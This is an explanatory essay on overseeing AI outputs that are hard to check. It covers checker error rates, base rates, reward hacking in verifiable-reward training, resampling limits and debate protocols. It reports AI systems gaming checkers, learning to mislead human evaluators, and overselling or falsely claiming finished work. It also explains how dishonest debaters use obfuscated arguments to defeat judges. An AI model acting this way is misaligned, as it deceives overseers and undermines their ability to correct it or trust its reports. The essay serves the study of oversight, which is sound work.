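# Overseeing AI where plausible wrong answers outnumber checkable right ones

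## Answers that can be checked and answers that only look right

AI oversight means deciding which of an AI system's outputs to accept and which to reject. The overseer is the person, group or system responsible for that decision. Overseers usually rely on a checker, which is anything that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a human reader, a second AI model, a suite of software tests or a program that verifies proofs. This works well where wrong answers are easy to recognise. A quick search can expose a wrong date, but one bad step on page thirty of a forty-page proof can go unnoticed through weeks of reading, and a mistaken claim about what causes a disease can go unnoticed for much longer.

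A checkable answer is one that the overseer can show to be right or wrong with an acceptable amount of time and effort. A plausible wrong answer is a wrong answer that the checker is likely to accept. Both depend on who or what is checking and the resources available. A specialist with a free month can check things that a general reader with ten minutes cannot, and an automated checker may have weaknesses no human shares. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automated checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that some AI models acting as judges will approve a response made up of a single colon. The colon is a plausible wrong answer for those judges, even though no person would accept it.

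### Why developers need a checker twice

The first use is in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, a checker scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Often the checker is a program that compares the final answer with an answer key (a list of answers that the developer treats as correct) or runs code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In a common version, the model writes several answers to one question, each answer earns 1 or 0, and training pushes the model towards answers that scored above the group's average. Gupta and Joshi note that the procedure amplifies whatever the checker accepts. Suppose the model writes eight answers, the checker accepts three, and one of those three is wrong. The average is 3/8, so each accepted answer gets a push of 5/8, including the wrong one.

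*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) assumes a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The expected reward is p = p_G + p_H, where p_G is the probability of a correct answer and p_H is the probability of a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Training raises p regardless of how it is split between p_G and p_H. If q is the wrong share of accepted answers, correctness falls whenever p times the growth rate of q exceeds (1 − q) times the growth rate of p. Reward keeps rising while correctness falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

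A developer cannot see it happening from the training record alone. Compare a run in which every accepted answer is right with a run, under the same checker, in which some are wrong. The questions, answers and rewards follow the same distribution in both, so any alarm computed from them goes off equally often in both. Moya and colleagues conclude that the developer needs outside information about correctness, for instance an audit of some accepted answers. (A monitor that can do the mathematics itself brings such information with it, so the result is less bleak than it first sounds.)

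Human checkers can be exploited too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on a stand-in for human approval and gave people three minutes to judge its answers about a long text. In one setting, the training raised the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, from 41.0% to 65.1%, but barely improved the model's accuracy.

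The second use comes after training, when somebody has to decide whether to merge the code, publish the theorem or act on the finding. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, don't mention problems and say they have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks, where a reader is also least likely to notice. An overseer who reuses the training checker at this stage learns little, because training has already favoured the errors that the checker misses.

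### Four kinds of task

When an AI system is asked who posed the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, and when, it has to recall a fact. A checker can find the answer, Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, in a minute by looking in a reference work such as Wikenigma's *The Jacobian conjecture*. There are many possible wrong answers, since any other name or year is wrong, but one look-up refutes any of them. Even without a source, recognising a fact tends to be easier than recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) offers a reason for language models: checking means making a choice such as true or false, while producing the answer means picking a whole sequence of words from the full vocabulary. Checking is harder for obscure facts that no convenient source records, where a likely-sounding name may be all the reader has.

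A calculation with a single final answer, such as a competition problem whose answer is 204, takes almost no effort to check once somebody has prepared an answer key. Without the key, the checker may have to redo the work. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as long as finding it. A slip in any intermediate line can produce a wrong answer such as 206, which looks as plausible as 204. Longer calculations can go wrong in more ways, but the key catches every error that changes the final answer.

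An answer key does not catch a right answer reached by bad reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests this on explanations of decisions made under rules that a computer can execute. When choosing between a faithful and an unfaithful explanation, a checker given only the outcome picks the wrong one 50.4% of the time, about as often as chance. Checking against a key can also fail when a correct answer is written differently, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". An audit that Gupta and Joshi cite found that four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference answer.

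When the answer is a long derivation, such as a proof, the checker has to read every line and decide whether it follows from what came before. Suppose each step of a twenty-step proof has one tempting false variant. There are then 2^20, or 1,048,576, versions of the proof, and only one is sound. At forty steps there are more than a trillion. Real proofs have fewer plausible wrong versions, because a false step often makes a later one visibly fail, but the number still grows with length. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that human evaluation costs more as reasoning gets longer, and that near the limit of expert ability evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors at all.

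Expert readers can miss such errors for years. Starting in 1993, several groups studied a paper by the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky in seminars and used it in their work, but none noticed that a key lemma was wrong as stated. Voevodsky discovered the mistake only around 2000, when he lectured on the material and a colleague, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked each step.

A research-level claim, such as that a new diet prolongs life, can be wrong in ways that reading the text won't reveal. The checker has to examine the data, code, measurements and choice of comparison group, and then judge whether they support the conclusion. The flaw may be in something nobody measured or in an assumption nobody wrote down. Each choice adds another way to reach an attractive wrong conclusion, and the checker has no fixed list of steps to follow. Wei observes that anyone can take a few seconds to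 propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that diet benefits a population would take years.

How many wrong answers get through in each case also depends on the base rate, the share of candidate answers that are correct before any checking.

### Is checking easier than finding?

Many people who think about AI oversight believe that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and much of their optimism rests on this. Jan Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) calls it a general principle that holds across many domains. Spectators, for example, can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose between phones they could never build. Computing has cleaner examples, such as recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that finding the pair is practically impossible,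 while checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was much harder to find than it is to check. The conjecture concerns functions, built from polynomials, that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. According to the conjecture, such a function has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced in July 2026 a counterexample found with the company's model Fable. Terence Tao's post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* shows how to check it. The determinant is −2 everywhere, and the function sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A function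 that sends three inputs to one output has no inverse, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. A brute-force search would very probably have missed this function, because some 1,300 coefficients had to vanish together and a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 free coefficients. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement, confirmed the example by computer.

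A proof that the conjecture was true would have had to cover every such function. People published many supposed proofs from 1939 onwards, and according to Wikenigma, mathematicians rejected every one for errors. Someone had to find the error in each proof, whereas checking the counterexample took only a brief calculation.

Leike's appeal to computer science also doesn't show that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems whose solutions are quick to check have no quick method of solution. But NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the conjecture compares checking with finding only for those problems. Outside NP, checking can be harder than finding. It is easy to write a program that halts, for example, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether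 it halts.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that when a question has a single correct answer, checking is never much harder than finding, because anyone who can produce the answer can compare it with a candidate. Finding can be much harder than checking, since someone who can only check might have to try exponentially many candidates. When a question has many correct answers, checking may be harder than finding, because the producer can pick an easy example while the checker must judge any candidate, including borderline cases. Proofs and research findings are mostly of this second kind.

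Causal claims from observational data can be especially hard to check. Suppose an AI system analyzes a million health records and reports that eating bison and broccoli makes people live three years longer. A checker could rerun the statistics in an afternoon and find no errors, but the claim could still be false, because people who can afford bison may also have better doctors. Adjusting for income would rule out that explanation but leave others, including some that involve factors missing from the records. An experiment that assigned diets at random would rule out far more of them, but it would take years.

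Leike admits that unaided people can't check everything, and he raises the worry that AI systems will learn to make proposals that look good but hide a fundamental flaw. He hopes that AI assistance will help people check them. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but if a second AI system names the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug, a person can run the program on that input and see whether it fails. This argument is strong for code but weaker for the diet study, where the objection "perhaps they were richer" may be as hard to confirm as the original claim.

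There is also some data on this belief. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built on difficult open-ended mathematics, three models checked their own solutions step by step. They consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, which the paper presents as grounds for optimism. But a model that approved every step would score exactly its own share of correct steps, so a higher score shows only that the model did better than it would have by approving everything.

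### Hard to produce, hard to check, hard to define

A task may be called hard because it is difficult to do, because its result is difficult to check, or because it has no clear criterion of success. Discussions of "hard tasks" often conflate these properties, though a task can have one without the others. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI systems, lists difficulty, verifiability and clear specification as separate requirements. Its rough test for clear specification is whether two experts who read the description would write checking programs that pass the same solutions.

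*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the danger of handing AI safety research to AI systems, uses a distinction that Leike drew in 2024 between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on what counts as success. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about them. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. They recognise a picture of a bus at once, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one, and they are fairly good judges of writing. The worrying fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement errs systematically, such as deciding what a body of experiments implies about a system's safety.

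| Task | Hard to produce? | Hard to check? | Clear criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring the product of two 1000-digit primes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding two 900-digit numbers by hand | Tedious | As tedious as doing it | Yes |
| A long proof of an open conjecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saying whether a picture shows a bus | No | No | No |
| Proposing a diet that prolongs life | No | Yes | Largely |
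| Judging what a set of experiments implies | Often | Yes | No |

Bowkis and colleagues give proving a mathematical result as an example of a crisp task. As the proof row shows, answers to a crisp task can be slow to check. Experts can agree completely on what a valid proof is and still need months to tell whether they have one.

Difficulty alone is a poor guide to where AI systems will do badly. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains the success of AI-written code similarly: statistical search generates candidate programs and a deterministic check rejects the bad ones. Fields without an independent checker cannot use this method. If this is right, overseers should expect the most capable output on tasks where they can easily check it, and should be slow to extend their trust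 in that output to other tasks.

### Outcome supervision and three alternatives

Outcome supervision means rewarding or judging an output by its final answer alone. It takes little effort and suits calculations with an answer key, but it doesn't help when the task is to produce the reasoning itself.

Process supervision means rewarding or judging each step of a model's reasoning. People can score the steps, or developers can train a process reward model to score them at scale. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes verifying an output from verifying the process that produced it. Despite its name, process supervision is mostly output verification, because the written steps are themselves output and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

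In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a less knowledgeable judge. One system defends an answer and the other attacks the step that looks weakest. The defender breaks that step into smaller ones and the attacker picks again, until the disputed point is small enough for the judge to settle. The judge never reads the whole argument, so the method depends on Leike's observation about bugs that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.

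Formal verification is the mechanical checking of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The author, human or AI, spells out every definition and inference, and a small program called the kernel tests each inference against fixed rules. Voevodsky turned to this approach, and Quanta Magazine (2015) describes him on a train, taking fifteen minutes to write a definition in Coq, a similar system, to persuade a colleague that the work was easy. With formal verification, people don't have to check the inferences themselves, but they still have to judge statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem in ordinary language.

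## Why a good checker still passes mostly wrong answers when right ones are rare

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 proofs, of which 10 are sound. A careful referee accepts 90% of sound proofs and 10% of unsound ones. The referee judges 900 of the 1,000 proofs correctly, but accepts 9 sound proofs and 99 unsound ones, so only about 8% of the accepted proofs are sound.

To put this generally, let p be the base rate, s the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f the false acceptance rate. A candidate is right and accepted with probability ps, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

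ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, 1,000 candidates come out as follows.

| Base rate p | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9 | 99 | about 8% |

*Odds Law* (2026) gives the same formula as odds: passing one check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by s/f. The referee's ratio is 9, which raises even odds to 9 to 1 but raises odds of 1 to 99 to only 1 to 11. For 90% of accepted answers to be right at a base rate of 1%, the ratio would have to be 891. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers could then accept only about one in a thousand wrong answers.

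A low base rate does no harm if f is zero. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that compared answers with a key on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. It rejected 10.4% of the right answers but accepted no wrong ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the published verdicts of eight AI models that judged answers to the same problems. On average, they accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. When a judge like that accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right rise by a factor of only 1.8, so at a base rate of 10%, just 17% of the accepted answers would be right.

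The formula requires s and f for the answers under review, but overseers usually have to measure them on other answers. *Odds Law* assumes that, among right answers and among wrong ones, the checker's error rate doesn't depend on how the answer was produced. This assumption no longer holds once a model has trained against the checker and learned its weaknesses.

### How length lowers the base rate

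Suppose a derivation has n steps that must all hold, and each step is right with probability r if the earlier ones are. The derivation is then sound with probability r^n. With 100 steps, about 37% of derivations are sound if each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% are sound if each step is 99.9% reliable. At 99% reliability, the base rate of sound derivations falls to 1% at about 460 steps, which puts the overseer in the bottom row of the table.

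Longer derivations are also harder to check. A reader who wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps will reject 63% of sound hundred-step derivations. Letting doubtful steps pass avoids these false rejections but also lets more real errors through.

The figure r^n is correct if every step is equally reliable and errors occur independently. Real errors often cluster, which makes long derivations more likely to be sound than r^n suggests. If each misunderstanding spoils a block of ten steps, a hundred-step derivation has only ten chances to go wrong, so 90% of derivations are sound when average reliability is 99% per step. Uneven difficulty has the opposite effect. If ninety-nine steps are 99.5% reliable and one crucial step is 50% reliable, the average is still about 99%, but only 30% of derivations are sound. A model that goes back and repairs its mistakes will also do better than its first-draft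 reliability implies.

Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand (2025) note in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that automated checkers trained to score reasoning steps often make the same assumption, treating the steps as independent, and they cite work that models the dependence instead. Errors can also compound when a step checker guides how an answer is written, because a bad early verdict changes everything that follows. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from the observation that seemingly harmless errors in a learned step checker can grow into catastrophic failures this way.

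### Drawing again until something passes

When right answers are rare, an overseer might keep asking for answers until the checker accepts one. This makes the overseer more likely to end up with an answer, but it doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. If each answer is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability f, then an answer is accepted with probability q = ps + (1 − p)f and is both right and accepted with probability ps. If the answers are independent attempts at the same problem, the accepted one is right with probability ps/q, however many attempts it took.

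Iyengar derives the exact success rate with at most N draws, when the system submits an accepted answer picked at random and counts a problem with no accepted answer as a failure:

(ps/q) × (1 − (1 − q)^N).

When p = 0.1, the referee accepts 18% of draws (q = 0.18). The chance of submitting a right answer rises from 9% with one draw to 43% with ten, then levels off at 50%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each task's original tests as the checker and much larger test suites to find out which accepted programs really worked. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals. This error went undetected because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Accepted programs from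 weaker models failed the larger suites more often than those from stronger models. Even with unlimited attempts, many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested.

Across a set of tasks, programs accepted on later attempts are more often wrong, because easy tasks tend to get an accepted program early, leaving mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures they measured for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It solves 87% of attempts on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the set, and 13% of attempts on hard ones. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On these figures, 16% of programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third. Extra attempts can therefore do net harm. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as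 much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

Human readers found the same pattern in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and a program compared the final answers with a key. Three mathematics PhDs then read 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group a solution came from. They judged 28% faulty where the first pass came on the first or second attempt, 35% where it came on the third or fourth, and 49% where it came on the fifth to eighth. Since the final answers matched the key, most of the faults were presumably bad reasoning or mistakes in the key. Two AI judges, given larger samples, flagged solutions at about half the human rate or less.

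Rao and colleagues explain the trend by estimating p from the pass rate. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If one attempt in two passes, an estimated 11% of accepted answers are wrong. If only one in eight passes, the estimate rises to 78%. These figures are rough, because one pass in eight attempts is weak evidence of the true rate, but a lower pass rate still implies that a larger share of accepted answers are wrong.

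If a checker gives scores, the overseer may be able to get past the ceiling by demanding a higher score. The overseer can draw answers until one clears a threshold, or draw a fixed number and keep the one with the highest score. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses both methods, whose accuracy on a given problem depends on the checker's ROC curve, which plots s against f as the threshold moves. The paper proves that the two methods reach the same accuracy with unlimited draws, and that results with many draws generally can't be predicted from results with few.

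Requiring a higher score helps only if the highest scores go to right answers. In Iyengar's data, picking the answer with the highest score from a combination of checkers succeeded 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when picking by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, picking by combined score succeeded about 43% of the time, worse than the 46–49% from asking a single judge.

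### Which errors survive

Checking also changes the mix of errors. Suppose that out of 1,000 wrong answers, 900 contain errors that the checker catches 95% of the time and 100 contain errors that it catches 20% of the time. The checker passes 45 of the first group and 80 of the second, so the hard-to-catch errors go from 10% of the wrong answers to 64% of those that pass.

The checker caught 87.5% of the wrong answers in that first pass. If a second checker with the same strengths and weaknesses examines the wrong answers that got through, it will catch only 47% of them, and nearly all of the 66 or so that remain will be of the hard kind. An overseer will be far too confident if they expect the second check to work as well as the first, or if they estimate the catch rate from planted errors that are easier to spot than the natural ones.

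Iyengar found that wrong HumanEval programs from stronger models passed the original tests more often, with rates ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weaker models' accepted programs are wrong. The two findings are compatible because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accepted every right program, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong one's. The strong model is still the better choice, even though each of its wrong programs is about twenty times as likely to pass the tests.

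This effect may be easier to fix for checkers that give scores. Iyengar compared two Llama models on MATH-500 and found that the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often under 16 of 19 scoring models. After the threshold was adjusted so that each model's right answers passed equally often, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. Test suites that only report pass or fail have no threshold to adjust.

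### When several checkers share a blind spot

Adding checkers can help a lot if they make different mistakes. Three independent checkers who each miss a flaw 30% of the time will all miss it 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. If they miss the same flaws, they will all miss it 30% of the time, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose all readers miss the same 20% of flaws, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook, and each independently misses one in eight of the others. Each reader still misses 30% overall. But all three together miss just over 20%, and a hundred readers would do hardly any better.

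Whether referees make independent mistakes can decide whether an overseer can work with rare right answers at all. At the base rate of 1%, an overseer could require three referees to accept a proof, each with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If their mistakes are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the proof is sound by 9, or 729 in all, and 88% of the proofs that pass are sound. However, the referees also reject 27% of the sound proofs. If all three make identical mistakes, only 8% of the proofs that pass are sound, the same as with one referee.

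AI judges share mistakes. In the MATH-500 data that Iyengar used, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote makes little difference. Going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. Iyengar shows that, on a given problem, extra votes lower the ceiling on success exactly when they raise the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. This happened on 61% of the MATH-500 problems.

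The judges' disagreements were more useful on GPQA, where nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when the system drew 64 answers per question. A forecast had predicted 10 points because it applied average acceptance rates to every question and ignored how the judges' accuracy varied with difficulty. An overseer would have to measure the judges' shared errors on the task at hand before knowing how much another judge would help.

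The system that produces an answer can also share a blind spot with its checker. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, has one model try to refute the claims another proposes, but warns that a flawed lemma both accept would go undetected. Choosing models from different families may help. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable one model's answer was according to a second model. On a broad multiple-choice test, this measure rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for chance. Many confident errors still scored as normal under the second model.

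### From recognising valid answers to producing them

A language model's base rate depends partly on how well it can tell valid answers from invalid ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for base models, which have been trained only to imitate a large body of text. They want to explain hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence.

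They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the training text, and half are errors drawn at random from all the plausible ones. The model takes the test through its own probabilities: it classifies a statement as valid if it would produce that statement with probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues then show that

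generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

Here V is the number of valid statements. δ measures calibration at the 1/E threshold, as the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text made up of statements above that threshold.

The proof considers the two ways of failing the test. If the model classifies 10% of all errors as valid, each of those errors has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than 10% of its output. If it classifies 10% of the valid training text as invalid, each statement in that text has a probability of at most 1/E, and a calibrated model must put about 10% of its output at or below that threshold. There are only V valid statements, so they can account for at most V/E of the output, and errors must make up the rest of that 10%. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up only half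 of the test.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. If the model misclassifies 10% of the items and δ is 1%, at least 18% of its responses must be wrong. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a simpler form of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

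The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, but they should only make hallucination worse. The assumption of calibration matters more. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, but later training can make it large, which leaves the bound too weak to be useful. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A system can avoid them entirely by answering from a fixed database, using a calculator for sums and otherwise saying "I don't know".

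A more serious limitation for oversight is that the bound works in only one direction. A model might give half its probability to a single popular misconception and divide the other half among true statements. A test that draws errors at random will almost never include that misconception, so the model can score nearly perfectly while half of what it produces is false. Plausible wrong answers are often of this kind. The bound is also weak when there are many valid answers relative to errors, because V/E is then large. And the test uses the model's own probabilities, so a poor result doesn't mean an outside checker with a reference book would do badly.

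Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. They propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, with t stated in the question. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident. If that confidence is accurate, at least 90% of the answers it offers will be right before any checking. A checker that passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would raise this to about 99%, unless the remaining errors are the ones it is worst at catching.

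## What theory proves about judging a debate between two AI systems

Debate is meant to get better verdicts from a weak judge by giving the judge an easier question. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. If telling a lie is harder than refuting one, training on wins and losses should teach both systems to open with the true answer. The overseer could then use the opening answer without running the debate.

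Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the defender claims seven. The rules require it to split the claim, so it says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The attacker disputes the three. The defender now says one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the attacker disputes the two. The defender says one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. The attacker disputes the claim about 14 and 15, and the defender has to say that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules against the defender. If the defender had said six, every split could have been true, and the attacker would have had nothing false to dispute.

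The judge checked four small additions and one number. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so a debate about the primes below a trillion takes forty splits. The debate stays short because it covers only one line of the argument.

### NP, PSPACE and what the judge has to read

The problems a judge can settle by reading a single argument form the class NP. Their solutions can be checked in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

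PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is one example, because a program can go through the numbers one by one and store only the running total. Another is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. NP lies inside PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger, though nobody has proved it.

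Irving and colleagues show that for any question in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer by judging an optimal debate with polynomially many turns. With one statement from one debater, the judge can confirm that some x passes a check. If the other debater can reply, the judge can confirm that some x survives every possible objection y. Each further turn adds another "for some" or "for every", and polynomially many of these are enough to express any question in PSPACE.

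The judge doesn't have to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the defender writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation, and the attacker names one gate whose output it says is wrong. The judge reads only the gate's name, its claimed output and its two inputs, which come to at most 43 bits for a computation with a trillion gates. For a question a million bits long whose answer depends on every bit, the paper gives a minimum of about 20 bits, but a large computation may need two or three times as many.

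### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that both sides play optimally, which in general requires unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues could approximate optimal play only in a toy setting, where debaters chose six pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to a classifier. Its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random.

It also assumes that the judge is right about the last small question. A mistake there decides the whole debate, and the debaters influence which question comes last. A judge who is right about 99% of small questions could be wrong in far more than 1% of debates, because a dishonest defender can build its case on the other 1%. The false acceptance rate on the questions an opponent would choose matters more than the average rate, and may be much higher. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, people's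 tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

Sometimes a judge can decide without understanding the subject. Someone who knows no category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, can still see that a statement about "functors" follows from three others that both sides accept. But the debaters must be able to show the judge the disputed fact, so they can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.

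Finally, the honest side must be able to find the flaw. In the example, the attacker had to know at every split which half contained the miscount. For primes below a trillion, the attacker would have to know the number of primes among half a trillion numbers at the first split.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that this last assumption fails in practice. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a loophole. Some debaters, for example, made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, they added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which hasn't seen what was said later. None of their changes stopped debaters from using obfuscated arguments, which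 are long arguments for a wrong answer containing a flaw that neither side can locate.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. A challenge to a random step finds the false one 1% of the time. Fifty different challenges find it half the time, so the judge has to check most of the steps to be reasonably sure of catching it. A sound argument survives every challenge and this one survives a single challenge 99% of the time, so in the notation of the last section s = 1 and f = 0.99. Surviving one challenge therefore raises even odds that an argument is sound to only about 1.01 to 1. An honest attacker can truthfully say that there is a mistake somewhere, but the judge can't rely on that claim because a dishonest attacker can say the same about a sound argument.

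A judge is more likely to catch a bad argument if its conclusion fails only when many steps are false. If 20 of 100 steps are false, ten random challenges will find at least one of them about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random challenges would probably expose a flaw if it were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

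The simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. The defender claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. A quick test shows that RSA-2048 is not prime, so one of those claims must be false. But an attacker that could identify the false claim each time the range was split would end up factoring the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor numbers that large.

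A judge might well find that argument suspicious. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. The debater builds one by picking a subclaim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater argues for that subclaim, then repeats the process with others. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

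This removes most of the power that debate has in the 2018 theorem. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the judge may also use randomness. These are roughly the questions for which someone could write out the whole argument and check it.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a form of debate that works within that limit. The defender writes out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. The attacker predicts how a person would judge each step and challenges one as wrong. The person judges only that step. Both systems do work roughly in proportion to the argument's length, but the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

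The honest side can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. Every step is small enough for a person to judge, and the theory assumes that the debaters can predict those judgements, so an honest attacker can find a false step by reading through the argument's steps (100 in the earlier example). The obfuscated argument worked only because it contained steps that neither side could settle.

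*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of the argument a person can judge may be far too long for anyone to write, even when the AI system's own computation is short. For example, if the argument's length grows as the cube of the computation's length, a computation of 10,000 steps needs an argument of a trillion steps.

A second version of the protocol allows for disagreement among people. Suppose the defender is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. It has to state the probability that a person would agree about the flaw, say 3/4. If the attacker objects, human raters say whether they agree about the flaw, and the defender wins if the share who do is close enough to 3/4.

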